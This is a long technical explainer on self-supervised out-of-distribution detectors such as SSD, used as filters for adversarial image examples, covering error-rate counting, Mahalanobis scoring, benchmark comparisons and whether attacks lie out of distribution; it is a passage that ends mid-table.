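# Self-supervised out-of-distribution scores as a filter for adversarial inputs, and the cost of the filter's errors

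## What does the filter decide, and how are its errors counted?

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector scores how unlike a model's training data each new input is. It was originally used to catch unfamiliar inputs. *Out-of-Distribution Data* (Karunanayake, Gunawardena and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a driving system trained on city streets, which should detect when it is on off-road terrain. A self-supervised detector learns what ordinary data look like from images without human labels. Some defences put such a detector in front of an image classifier to filter out adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has changed slightly so that a model misclassifies them.

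*Morphence-2.0* (Amich, Kaboudi and Eshete, 2022) describes a defence that sends images with high out-of-distribution scores to models trained to resist attacks. All other images go to ordinary models, which do better on benign inputs (those that nobody has tampered with). How well the defence works depends on how often the filter misses adversarial images and how often it flags benign ones.

### Adversarial examples and the attacker's limit

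The best-known adversarial example is a photograph of a panda. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed each pixel value by at most 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step an 8-bit image can record, and a person sees no difference between the original and the altered copy. The classifier labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence and the copy "gibbon" with 99.3%, according to a caption in the radiology overview *Convolutional neural networks*.

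Goodfellow and colleagues used a linear model to explain why small changes to an image can have a large effect on a model's output. Suppose a model multiplies each of n pixel values by a weight and adds up the results, and the weights have an average magnitude of m. An attacker who shifts every value by ε in the harmful direction changes the total by ε·m·n. This change grows with n even if ε stays small, and a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels already has 3,072 values. They hypothesised that deep networks, though not linear, are close enough to linear for the same thing to happen.

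The perturbation limit, written ε, is the largest change the attacker may make, and it must be stated with a measure of size. *Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) lists the usual measures: L∞ is the largest change to any one pixel value, L2 is the straight-line distance between the original and altered images, and L0 is the number of altered pixels. A common limit for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes, is an L∞ change of 8 out of 255 brightness levels. Amich and colleagues allowed 0.3 on both CIFAR-10 and MNIST (handwritten digits). If their pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is more than nine times the common CIFAR-10 limit, which makes their results hard to compare with those of other papers.

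Four attacks recur in the measurements. FGSM, PGD and Carlini-Wagner are "white-box" attacks, which require access to the model's internals to compute gradients (the direction of pixel changes that increases the model's error fastest). SPSA is a "black-box" attack, which requires only the model's outputs.

- FGSM, the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues, takes a single step: x′ = x + ε·sign(∇L), where L is the model's loss, the quantity that training tries to make small.
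- PGD, projected gradient descent, takes many smaller steps of the same kind, usually from a random starting point, and pulls the image back inside the limit after each one.
- Carlini-Wagner (C&W), which Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner introduced in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), looks for a very small change that still fools the model. It minimises the size of the change and a penalty for failing to fool the model, both at once.
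- SPSA queries the model over and over with variations of one image and uses the answers to work out which way to move.

### Adversarial training and what it costs

The most widely studied defence is adversarial training, in which the model learns from adversarial examples along with their correct labels. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a problem with two layers:

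min over θ of E [ max over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

In the inner layer, the attacker looks for the change δ to image x, with true label y, that increases the model's loss the most. In the outer layer, the trainer adjusts the model's parameters θ to keep the average loss low under these worst-case changes. In practice, PGD approximates the inner search.

Their CIFAR-10 network reached 95.2% accuracy on benign images with ordinary training. With PGD training it reached 87.3% on benign images (its clean accuracy) and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack (its robust accuracy). Robust accuracy has risen a good deal since that 2017 result. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models with ordinary ones. The most robust CIFAR-10 model under the 8/255 limit had 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy against AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. But the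 CIFAR-10 models under that limit were still, on average, 7.59 points less accurate on benign images than ordinary models of matching design. The average gap was 8.52 points on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and 17.47 on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. About half of these matches are to a related design because nobody had published a figure for the exact one. With exact matches alone, the average gap is 7.92 points on CIFAR-10 and 13.96 on CIFAR-100.

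Adversarial training does not always lower accuracy on clean inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues found that it reduced an MNIST model's error on clean digits from 0.94% to 0.84%. *Robust Alignment* (2026) reports gains in both clean and robust accuracy, but over earlier adversarial training methods, which are a weaker baseline for clean accuracy than ordinary training. For the small CIFAR-10 classifier in *Morphence-2.0*, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy from 83.63% to 75.37%.

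Those 8.26 points are the reason for wanting a filter. Most users send benign images, but adversarial training reduces accuracy for all of them to protect against the few who send adversarial ones. A defender who could tell benign from adversarial inputs would use the hardened model only where it helps. One entry in Bunzel's comparison gives some support for the general idea of mixing models. Among the CIFAR-10 systems under the 8/255 limit, the one that came closest to the best ordinary classifier, 4.27 points behind it, combines a robust classifier with a non-robust one.

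### A score and a threshold

A detector computes a score s(x) for each input, and the filter flags the input if s(x) ≥ τ, where τ is the threshold. In *Morphence-2.0* the score is a Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how spread out the training data are in each direction. Xu and colleagues instead run the classifier on both the image and a simplified copy, with fewer colours or some blurring, and use the difference between the two predictions as the score.

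A filter for adversarial inputs has a narrower task than an OOD detector, because it should flag only inputs that someone has tampered with. If an untampered photograph shows a kind of animal that was not in the classifier's training data, a high score is correct as OOD detection but a false alarm as attack detection. Adversarial examples also seem poorly suited to detection by a distance score. Karunanayake and colleagues separate shifts in meaning (a new class of object) from shifts in appearance (a familiar object, altered), and among shifts in appearance they place adversarial examples closest to ordinary data.

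The table shows how the errors are counted for a hypothetical filter tested on 1,000 benign and 1,000 attacked images. Each row gives the number of images with scores in one band and the error rates if the defender sets τ at the bottom of that band.

| Score | Benign images | Attacked images | FPR (α) | FNR (β) | TPR (1 − β) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to under 10 | 500 | 40 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
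| 10 to under 20 | 300 | 110 | 50% | 4% | 96% |
| 20 to under 30 | 120 | 200 | 20% | 15% | 85% |
| 30 to under 40 | 60 | 300 | 8% | 35% | 65% |
| 40 and over | 20 | 350 | 2% | 65% | 35% |

Suppose τ is 30. Eighty benign images score 30 or more, so the false-positive rate (FPR, or α) is 80/1,000 = 8%. Of the attacked images, 40 + 110 + 200 = 350 score below 30 and pass the filter, so the false-negative rate (FNR, or β) is 350/1,000 = 35%. The filter catches the other 65%, which is the true-positive rate (TPR), also called the detection rate. Each rate is calculated from only one of the two groups, so the half-and-half mix of the test set doesn't affect it.

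Lowering τ to 20 catches 200 more attacks and adds 120 false alarms. Raising it to 40 cuts the false alarms from 80 to 20 but lets 300 more attacks through. With a given scoring method, the defender can only reduce one error by increasing the other. Amich and colleagues saw this tradeoff on CIFAR-10, where they set τ at a percentile of the scores of benign images. At the 95th percentile, the filter caught 44% of PGD images. At the 90th, it caught all of them but also flagged more benign images.

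AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) describes the score without fixing a threshold. Pairing every attacked image with every benign one makes a million pairs here. The attacked image has the higher score in 885,000 of them, counting each pair from the same band as half, so the AUROC is 88.5%. Guessing would give 50%. AUROC is useful for comparing detectors, but a deployed filter has to use one threshold, and a detector with a respectable AUROC can still miss many attacks at any false-alarm rate the operator would accept. Xu and colleagues' detector had an AUROC of 95.74% on CIFAR-10. At the threshold they chose, it flagged 4.93% of benign images and missed about 15% of successful attacks.

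That 15% is an average over eleven attacks. The same filter caught at least 98% of the images from every C&W variant but only about 21% of those from FGSM, the oldest and simplest attack in the set. A false-negative rate should therefore be reported with the name of the attack. The false-positive rate also varied with the images. Xu and colleagues chose each threshold so that no more than 5% of one sample of benign images would exceed it, but 8.33% of new ImageNet images did.

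### Two traps in the published figures

Papers on attack detection call an attack "positive", while papers on OOD detection often use that label for ordinary inputs. Karunanayake and colleagues, for instance, define a detector as a function that returns 1 for in-distribution inputs and 0 for everything else. Under that labelling, a "true positive" is an ordinary input that passes, and a "false positive" is an outlier that passes. The standard OOD metric "FPR at 95% TPR" is then the share of outliers that the detector misses when the threshold lets 95% of ordinary inputs pass. This is the table's β when α is 5%.

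For the invented filter with τ at 30, a security paper would report an FPR of 8% at a TPR of 65%, while an OOD paper would report an FPR of 35% at a TPR of 92% on the same images. Only the AUROC is the same under both conventions, provided the score changes sign when the labels are swapped.

Failed attacks can also distort the detection rate. If an attacker alters an image and the classifier still gets it right, the image is not an adversarial example under the formal definitions in both *Morphence-2.0* and the survey by Karunanayake and colleagues. Experimenters can easily count such images among the attacks anyway. Xu and colleagues keep the groups separate. On CIFAR-10, their filter flagged 84.53% of successful attacks and 22.22% of failed ones. If a fifth of the attacked images were failures, pooling the two groups would lower the detection rate to about 72%, with no change in the filter.

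How to count failed attacks depends on the filter's purpose. A failed attack that passes the filter does not reduce accuracy, because the ordinary model labels it correctly. But an operator who wants to detect probing would still want it flagged, so Xu and colleagues do not count such a flag as a false alarm. Amich and colleagues report one figure per attack for the images their filter flagged, without separating failed attacks from successful ones, although their undefended CIFAR-10 model still classified 19.98% of the FGSM images and 38.96% of the SPSA images correctly.

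### What happens to a flagged input

The simplest response is to reject the input. Xu and colleagues' filter does this, and they imagine an autonomous drone that returns to base when it detects something suspicious. Every false alarm then leaves a user without an answer, even when the classifier would have got it right.

A system can also try to clean the image and classify the result. MagNet, a 2017 defence by Dongyu Meng and Hao Chen, passes images through an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it, in the hope that this removes the attacker's changes. Simpler cleaning can also work, at least against an attacker who does not expect it. When Xu and colleagues cut CIFAR-10 images to 16 levels per colour, accuracy on one set of C&W images rose from 0% to 84%, while accuracy on benign images fell from 94.84% to 93.11%. A false alarm does little harm here, since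 most benign images are still classified correctly after cleaning.

Amich and colleagues pass flagged images to a more robust model. Their CIFAR-10 system uses ten models at a time. In the version with the filter, nine of them are adversarially trained, and a flagged image gets its label from whichever of the nine is most confident. A benign image flagged by mistake still gets a label, but a somewhat less reliable one. If the nine models were as accurate on benign images as the single adversarially trained classifier, a hundred false alarms would produce about eight extra mistakes, whereas a filter that rejects flagged images would leave all hundred without a label.

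## How does a self-supervised detector compute its distance score?

The filter in *Morphence-2.0* takes its score from SSD (self-supervised outlier detection). In *SSD*, Sehwag, Chiang and Mittal (2021) asked whether an OOD detector needs labelled training data, since labels are expensive and unlabelled images are plentiful. Amich and colleagues chose SSD for *Morphence-2.0* because it works without labels and, by their account, outperformed all other OOD detectors when they submitted their paper.

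SSD first trains an encoder on ordinary images. The encoder is a network that turns an image into a list of numbers called features. SSD then measures how far a new image's features are from those of the training images.

### Training the encoder

The training method is contrastive learning. The program makes two views of each of the N images in a batch by randomly altering the image, for instance by cropping it or changing its colours. The encoder learns to give similar features to views of the same image and dissimilar features to views of different images.

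The loss is called NT-Xent (normalized temperature-scaled cross-entropy). It comes from SimCLR, a training method that Ting Chen and colleagues introduced in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (2020). For a view i whose partner is view j, the loss is

ℓ(i) = −log [ exp(u_i·u_j / t) / sum over all k ≠ i of exp(u_i·u_k / t) ]

and training minimises the average of ℓ(i) over all 2N views. The symbols have these meanings:

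- x_i is a view, f is the encoder, and h is the projection head, a small two-layer network that SSD needs only during training.
- u_i = h(f(x_i)) / ‖h(f(x_i))‖ is the output for view i, scaled to length 1.
- u_i·u_j is the cosine similarity of two outputs. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.
- k runs over every view in the batch except i itself, so it includes the partner j.
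- t is the temperature, which controls how sharply the loss separates similar views from less similar ones.

The fraction inside the logarithm is the partner's share of the total, so the loss approaches zero as the partner becomes much more similar to view i than any other view in the batch is. Sehwag and colleagues used batches of 512 images, so each view had one partner and was contrasted with 1,022 views of other images.

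A batch of two images, with two views each, shows the effect of the temperature t. Suppose view i has a similarity of 0.8 with its partner and of 0.1 and −0.2 with the two views of the other image. At t = 0.5, the value SSD uses, the three exponentials are 4.95, 1.22 and 0.67, so the partner's share is 72% and the loss is 0.32. At t = 0.1, the partner's share is 99.9% and the loss is about 0.001, so further training on these views would hardly change the encoder.

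Sehwag and colleagues say low temperatures hurt detection because of this saturation. With CIFAR-10 as the ordinary data and CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar data, lowering t from 0.5 to 0.001 cut a small network's AUROC from 89.5% to 66.7% and its classification accuracy from 90.5% to 70.8%. Scaling the outputs to length 1 also matters. In the SimCLR experiments, an encoder without this step matched views better but produced features less useful for classification.

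Sehwag and colleagues argue that an encoder trained in this way can detect unfamiliar images because it learns the typical content of the training images, so the features of an image without that content will be far from theirs. The loss does not guarantee this. Training uses only ordinary images, and no term in the formula determines where the features of an unfamiliar image will go.

### A distance in units of spread

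After training, SSD drops the projection head and scales the encoder's own output to length 1, which gives the feature vector z = f(x)/‖f(x)‖. An algorithm called k-means then sorts the training features into clusters, each gathered around its own average. For every cluster m, SSD computes the mean μ_m and the covariance matrix Σ_m, which describes how much the features vary in each direction. The score of a new image is

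s(x) = min over clusters m of (z − μ_m)ᵀ Σ_m⁻¹ (z − μ_m)

The score is the squared Mahalanobis distance from the image to the nearest cluster. The vector z − μ_m is the image's shift from the cluster's centre, and multiplying by the inverse matrix Σ_m⁻¹ divides the squared shift in each direction by the cluster's variance in that direction.

Suppose there are only two features and one cluster, centred on zero. The features vary independently, with variances of 4 and 0.04. A point (a, b) then has the score a²/4 + b²/0.04.

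| Shift from the centre | Squared Euclidean length | Score |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 4 | 4/4 = 1 |
| (0, 0.6) | 0.36 | 0.36/0.04 = 9 |

The first point is much farther from the centre by ordinary distance, but training images have a standard deviation of 2 in that direction, so its shift of 2 is only one standard deviation. The second point's shift of 0.6 is three standard deviations, because the standard deviation in its direction is 0.2. A small change to an image could therefore score high if it moved the features in a direction where ordinary images barely vary, though the formula doesn't guarantee that an attack will do this.

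The training points in this example score 2 on average, because each feature contributes an average of 1. With d features and one cluster, the average is d, so a raw score of 1,000 may be ordinary for an encoder with 2,000 features. A score is meaningful only when compared with the scores of other images.

When features are correlated, the same calculation applies along rotated axes. Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, write the distance as a sum over these axes, with each squared shift divided by the variance along its axis.

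Sehwag and colleagues tested whether dividing by the variance helps by computing the AUROC along each axis separately, with CIFAR-10 as the ordinary data and CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar data. The axes with the largest variance, which dominate a Euclidean distance, were the worst at distinguishing the two datasets. Janiak and colleagues got more mixed results with large pretrained models. Some came close to their best detection rate with only a few high-variance axes, others only with most of the axes, and one did best with mainly low-variance axes. Dividing by the variance is a sensible default, but how much it helps depends on the encoder.

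### One cluster, and a threshold from held-out images

The formula allows any number of clusters, but Sehwag and colleagues use one. They compared features from the successive blocks of a ResNet, a common type of image network. Adding clusters improved detection with features from the first three blocks but worsened it with features from the last. Since the last block gave the best detection overall, they used its features with a single cluster. The minimum in the formula then has no effect, and the score is the distance from the average of all training images' features.

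The paper gives no theoretical reason why one cluster works best. Contrastive training may spread images out instead of gathering them by class, leaving k-means without tight groups to find, but that can't be the full explanation, because one cluster also worked best when the encoder was trained with class labels. The number of clusters was also chosen on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, one of the pairs on which the paper reports results, which may have slightly improved its result for that pair.

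To set the threshold τ, Sehwag and colleagues hold back some ordinary images as a calibration set. They don't use these images to train the encoder or to compute the mean or the covariance. Suppose the set has 1,000 images and the operator wants 95% of ordinary inputs to pass. The program ranks the images' scores and places τ just above the 950th lowest. About 5% of new images of the same kind should then score above τ.

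The images must be new to the detector because the encoder and covariance matrix fit the training images too closely. Training images therefore tend to score lower than new ones, so a threshold based on them would flag more than 5% of ordinary inputs. Like Amich and colleagues' percentile rule, this method controls the false-positive rate but not the false-negative rate.

### How well SSD detects unfamiliar images

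For their main results, Sehwag and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 for 500 passes through the data. For comparison, they trained a supervised network (one that learns from class labels) for just as long and scored its features with the same kind of distance. The comparison slightly favored the supervised network, because they tried several numbers of clusters and reported its best result.

The table gives some of the tested pairs. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, Textures contains close-up patterns, and STL-10 contains larger photographs in ten classes, nine of which are also in CIFAR-10. The last column gives the share of unfamiliar images that SSD missed when the threshold let 95% of ordinary images pass.

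| Ordinary data | Unfamiliar data | SSD, AUROC (%) | Supervised, AUROC (%) | Missed by SSD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 99.6 | 99.6 | 2.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Textures | 97.6 | 97.8 | 14.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 90.6 | 90.6 | 50.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 94.9 | 94.5 | 20.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | Textures | 82.9 | 98.8 | 65.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 69.6 | 55.3 | 89.4 |
| STL-10 | CIFAR-100 | 94.8 | 84.0 | 29.9 |

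House numbers look nothing like the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10, and SSD detects nearly all of them. CIFAR-100 images are much harder to detect because they are the same kind of photographs as CIFAR-10's and only the classes differ. Despite an AUROC of 90.6%, SSD misses half of them at a 5% false-alarm rate. When CIFAR-100 is the in-distribution set and CIFAR-10 images are the outliers, SSD misses 89.4% of the outliers, while a filter that flagged 5% of all images at random would miss 95%.

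Earlier detectors that used no labels did worse than SSD. An autoencoder trained on CIFAR-10 had an AUROC of 2.5% against SVHN, so it nearly always rated a house number as more ordinary than a CIFAR-10 image. Its average AUROC over four pairs of datasets was 27.0%, compared with 80.9% for an encoder trained to predict how far an image had been rotated and 88.7% for SSD.

The comparison with supervised features is closer. SSD had the higher AUROC on 15 of the 23 pairs in the main comparison and tied on three. It had a clear lead on STL-10, which has only 5,000 labelled training images. Adding 10,000 unlabelled images to the training set, which a supervised network cannot use without labels, raised SSD's AUROC against CIFAR-100 from 94.7% to 99.4%.

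The lowest AUROC in the main comparison is for ImageNet against ImageNet-O, a set of photographs of objects outside ImageNet's classes, chosen to be hard to detect. SSD scores 45.2%, which is worse than guessing, and the supervised network scores 75.5%. These two figures may have been swapped, because the paper's appendix lists the other ImageNet results under the opposite headings. On textures, for example, SSD scores 95.4% in the main comparison and 85.4% in the appendix. If the ImageNet-O figures were swapped, it was the supervised network that did worse than guessing.

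Every outlier in these experiments is either a natural photograph or a synthetic pattern such as random noise. Sehwag and colleagues report no test on adversarial examples in the main text or the appendix, so the shares of missed outliers in the table are not false-negative rates for attacks.

### Adding a few outliers, or labels

Sehwag and colleagues also describe two extensions. The first, SSD_k, is for a defender who already has a few examples of the outliers to expect, k from each of their classes. Its score is the difference between two distances:

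s(x) = (z − μ_in)ᵀ Σ_in⁻¹ (z − μ_in) − (z − μ_U)ᵀ S_U⁻¹ (z − μ_U)

Here μ_in and Σ_in describe the ordinary images, and μ_U and S_U describe the known outliers. An image scores high if it is far from the ordinary images and close to the known outliers.

S_U is hard to estimate because a few dozen images are too few to estimate how thousands of features vary together. Sehwag and colleagues make ten altered copies of each outlier and use a "shrunk" estimate of the covariance, which pulls the raw estimate towards a simpler matrix. For CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, with five examples per class, shrinkage raised the AUROC from 69.6% to 77.1%, and adding the altered copies raised it further to 78.3%. The average over four pairs of datasets rose from 88.7% to 92.5%.

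Five examples from each class of CIFAR-100 add up to 500 images, so "few" is relative. The examples also don't always help. For STL-10 against CIFAR-100, using them lowered the AUROC from 94.8% to 90.0%. A defender could try the same approach with samples of known attacks, though Sehwag and colleagues did not.

The second extension, SSD+, uses class labels during training. It treats all views with the same label as partners, so the loss for view i becomes

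ℓ(i) = −log [ (1/(2N_y − 1)) · sum over k ≠ i with the same label of exp(u_i·u_k / t) / sum over all k ≠ i of exp(u_i·u_k / t) ]

where N_y is the number of images in the batch that share view i's label. Earlier methods added a supervised loss to a self-supervised one and had to tune the balance between the two. SSD+ has no such balance to tune.

Labels raised the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 from 90.6% to 93.4%, and for CIFAR-100 against SVHN from 94.9% to 98.2%. The gain for CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 was much smaller, from 69.6% to 71.0% according to the appendix. Sehwag and colleagues quote 78.3% for this pair when they compare SSD+ with rival detectors, but that number comes from a classifier's confidence, not the distance score. On STL-10, labels made detection slightly worse. Amich and colleagues describe using SSD without labels, but their classifiers already need labelled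 images, so they could have used SSD+ without labelling any more.

### Other ways to score the same features

In *CSI*, Tack, Mo and colleagues (2020) changed the training task so that the encoder learns to distinguish an image both from other images and from shifted copies of itself. A referee in NeurIPS's reviews of *CSI* (2020) describes these shifts as mainly rotations. *CSI* pairs this training with a score designed for it. In Sehwag and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-10, CSI and SSD performed about equally, scoring 99.8% and 99.6% against SVHN, and 89.2% and 90.6% against CIFAR-100. CSI did better when only one CIFAR-10 class counted as ordinary, averaging 94.3% to SSD's 90.0%.

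Nearest-neighbour detection keeps the encoder but replaces the Mahalanobis distance. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, score an image by the distance from its features to those of the k-th closest training image. The Mahalanobis distance assumes that the training features form a rough ellipse around their mean. If they formed a ring instead, a point in the empty middle would get the lowest possible Mahalanobis score, even though its nearest neighbours would all be far away. On ImageNet, the nearest-neighbour method reduced the share of missed outliers by 24.77% compared with SSD+, at the threshold that passes 95% of ordinary images.

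### SSD among the detectors of 2025 and 2026

Most recent work on distance scores adds a detector to an already trained classifier, often a very large one, without retraining it. The Mahalanobis distance works well on some of these classifiers and badly on others. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, traced much of the problem to the length of the feature vectors, which varied far more than the method assumes. Images with short vectors got low scores whether or not they were familiar, so the detector often mistook plain black or single-colour images, which produce short vectors, for familiar ones.

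Müller and Hein's remedy is to scale every feature vector to length 1 before computing the distance. Across 44 ImageNet models, this lowered the average share of missed outliers from 42.5% to 34.9%, with 95% of ordinary images passing. Nearest-neighbour distance missed 48.9%. SSD already scaled its features this way, and Müller and Hein cite its labelled version as an earlier case, though there the scaling was also part of the training.

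One of the 44 models is a ResNet-50 with supervised contrastive training, which SSD+ also uses. On this model, the distance missed 95.5% of outliers without scaling and 44.5% with it. The best of the 44, a much larger model pretrained on more data, missed 17.7% with the same scaled distance. The choice of encoder matters a great deal, and SSD's encoder is old and fairly small.

*MahaVar* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) is the newest comparison and follows OpenOOD, a shared benchmark for OOD detectors. Kim and Yoon noticed that an ordinary image is usually close to one class and far from the others, while an unfamiliar image has more even distances. Their score therefore combines the distance to the nearest class with the variance of the distances across classes. Each table cell gives the average AUROC, followed by the share of outliers missed when 95% of ordinary images pass.

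| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, unscaled features | 88.12% / 66.50% | 66.85% / 90.68% | 80.24% / 62.86% |
| Mahalanobis++ | 90.80% / 49.64% | 82.75% / 70.33% | 87.75% / 47.42% |
| Nearest neighbours | 91.81% / 45.73% | 78.35% / 78.69% | 83.36% / 63.07% |
| MahaVar | 91.12% / 45.56% | 83.80% / 68.03% | 88.64% / 44.74% |

MahaVar has the best averages on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet among the 17 methods in Kim and Yoon's main comparison. On CIFAR-10, nearest-neighbour scoring has a higher AUROC, and several scores based on the classifier's outputs miss fewer outliers, with the best missing 39.78%. The comparison doesn't include SSD, whose published results can't be added directly to the table because they came from a different network and a different mix of outliers. SSD also couldn't use MahaVar's variance term as it stands, because with one cluster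 there is only one distance. In the table, even good detectors miss a large share of natural outliers at a 5% false-alarm rate.

Janiak and colleagues used only ordinary images to try to predict which encoders suit the Mahalanobis distance. They predicted this well by combining the number of directions in which neighbouring features vary with how steeply the variance within each class falls from the widest direction to the narrowest. This could help a defender choose an encoder before any outliers are available.

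Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, doubt that such refinements can solve the underlying problem. They argue that feature-based detectors equate being far from the training features with being out-of-distribution, which causes errors that larger models and more data don't remove. They mainly criticize detectors built on supervised classifiers. SSD doesn't learn classes, but it too learns only from ordinary images, and its 69.6% on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 is the kind of failure they have in mind, where many images of unfamiliar objects end up with features that look ordinary.

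## Do adversarial examples lie outside the training distribution?

SSD can filter out attacks only if they move images away from the training data, at least in the encoder's features. Amich and Eshete, who also co-wrote *Morphence-2.0*, argue that they do. Their paper *Rethinking Machine Learning Robustness via its Link with the Out-of-Distribution Problem* (2022) treats adversarial examples as a special case of out-of-distribution data. Other researchers stress that an attacked photograph of a cat is still a photograph of a cat. In measurements, attacked images differ from benign ones as a group, but a distance score often isn't enough to determine whether a single image has been attacked.

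### The evidence that attacks raise the score

When Amich and Eshete ran SSD on attacked CIFAR-10 images, it flagged 90% of those made with FGSM and 87% of those made with PGD. They chose the threshold so that benign images would pass, and they report that their full defence did not change accuracy on benign images from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They give detection rates only for CIFAR-10.

Their CIFAR-10 attacks were large. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, their limit of 0.2 lets each pixel change by 51 brightness levels, compared with the usual 8. (They used 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on ImageNet.) They also ran FGSM with limits below 0.05 on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. The score stayed above the filter's threshold down to a limit of 0.001. Weaker attacks did not trigger the filter, but the classifier still got more than 94% of the images right.

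This result is odd, though it would be strong evidence for the premise if it held up. A change of 0.001 is about a quarter of one brightness level, and saving the image in an ordinary 8-bit format would erase it. A detector that passes benign images but flags them after so small a change may be reacting to a difference in how the experiment processed the two sets. Amich and Eshete also describe a single score for each attack size, presumably an average, which does not show how many images stayed below the threshold.

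A high score also doesn't mean that an attack worked. At a limit of 0.2, the undefended CIFAR-10 model still classified about 54% of the FGSM images correctly. If SSD flagged 90% of the same images, then at least 43 in every 100 were both flagged and correctly classified. The score seems to respond to the alteration, whether or not the alteration fools the classifier. Darkening photographs cut the same model's accuracy from 95.19% to 50.33%, and Amich and Eshete count these images as out-of-distribution too, so an image may be flagged when there was no attack.

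### Groups of attacks differ from groups of benign inputs

*On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* (Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues, 2017) compares whole groups of inputs. Its test uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which roughly means mapping every input to a long list of features and measuring the distance between the two groups' averages. The groups count as different if two groups from the same distribution would produce a distance at least that large less than 5% of the time.

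On MNIST, 50 FGSM images were enough for the test to find a difference in all 200 trials. The test needed 100 images for JSMA, an attack that changes about 20 pixels per image. Even with 500 images, it did not detect an attack on decision trees that changes about one pixel. On Android malware and medical data, groups of 10 to 50 examples were enough.

Grosse and colleagues also argue that adversarial examples must follow a different distribution from the training data, because otherwise the classifier would get them right. This is true within each class. If the classifier gets nearly all attacked cats wrong, they can't be distributed like ordinary cats. But a filter doesn't have access to the true class. Suppose an attack gave every cat the features of an ordinary dog and every dog the features of an ordinary cat. The classifier would be wrong every time, but with equal numbers of cats and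 dogs, the overall distribution of features would be unchanged. The argument therefore doesn't guarantee that a filter has anything to detect.

Harmless changes also raise the MMD. The MMD was 0.105 between unaltered MNIST training and test images, and a fairly large FGSM attack raised it to 0.603. Mirroring the images raised it to 0.306, and subsampling them, which removes detail, raised it to 2.159. The test detects that a group of images is unusual, but an attack is only one possible reason.

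The test also becomes less reliable as the group shrinks. Grosse and colleagues write that statistical tests "cannot detect adversarial examples on a per-input basis". They tried the kernel test and some simple outlier rules on single inputs, but many of these methods couldn't handle high-dimensional data with good confidence. They then trained the classifier to put adversarial examples in a separate class. This can detect single adversarial inputs, but unlike SSD, it needs examples of attacks for training.

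Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *USAD*, measured how quickly an MMD test loses power as groups of images get smaller. Using features from the attacked classifier, the test detected 91% of attacked groups of 100 images, 78% of groups of 50 and 59% of groups of 20. Their own test, which measures how widely the features spread and how they respond to added noise, detected almost every attacked group of ten at a limit of 4/255. That is a big improvement, but an alarm about ten images doesn't identify which of them to send to the robust branch. Zhou and colleagues also note that a harmless shift in the data can set off their test.

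### Why a higher average doesn't identify single attacks

Suppose the scores of benign images follow a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, and the scores of attacked images follow the same curve moved up to an average of 120. Then 84% of attacked images score above the average benign image. But to flag only 5% of benign images, the filter needs a threshold of about 133, so it misses 74% of attacked images.

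Averaging scores over a group makes detection much easier. The average of n scores has a standard deviation of 20/√n, so the two curves narrow as n grows, while the gap between them stays at 20 points.

| Images per group | Standard deviation of the average | Threshold for 5% false alarms | Attacked groups detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0 | 132.9 | 26% |
| 5 | 8.9 | 114.7 | 72% |
| 10 | 6.3 | 110.4 | 94% |
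| 20 | 4.5 | 107.4 | 99.8% |

These figures are for groups in which every image is adversarial. If only two images in a group of ten are adversarial, the detection rate falls from 94% to 16%.

The top row applies to a filter that sorts images one at a time. To keep both error rates at 5%, such a filter would need a gap of about 66 points between the averages, more than three times the gap in this example. A filter can therefore miss three attacks in four even when there is a clear statistical difference between benign and attacked images.

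### Sixteen detectors tested on single images

Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors*, tested 16 detectors that work with an already trained classifier. The classifiers were trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet or a 200-class subset of ImageNet. The four attacks were:

- FGSM and PGD, with a limit of 8/255 on the CIFAR datasets and 4/255 on ImageNet.
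- DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that makes the classifier switch to another class.
- Masked PGD, which alters only a small patch of the image but has no limit on the size of the change, so a person can see it.

The table gives the AUROC (%) of four of the detectors. The relative Mahalanobis score subtracts a distance to the training data as a whole. The confidence score is the probability the classifier assigns to its top class, and a low score counts as a sign that the image is unfamiliar.

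| Data and detector | PGD | FGSM | DeepFool | Masked PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Mahalanobis | 84.48 | 79.22 | 79.60 | 69.86 |
| CIFAR-10, relative Mahalanobis | 82.70 | 80.66 | 85.75 | 75.84 |
| CIFAR-10, nearest neighbours | 69.18 | 82.08 | 85.84 | 75.02 |
| CIFAR-10, confidence | 43.62 | 81.14 | 86.85 | 74.68 |
| ImageNet, Mahalanobis | 99.95 | 52.93 | 49.18 | 89.98 |
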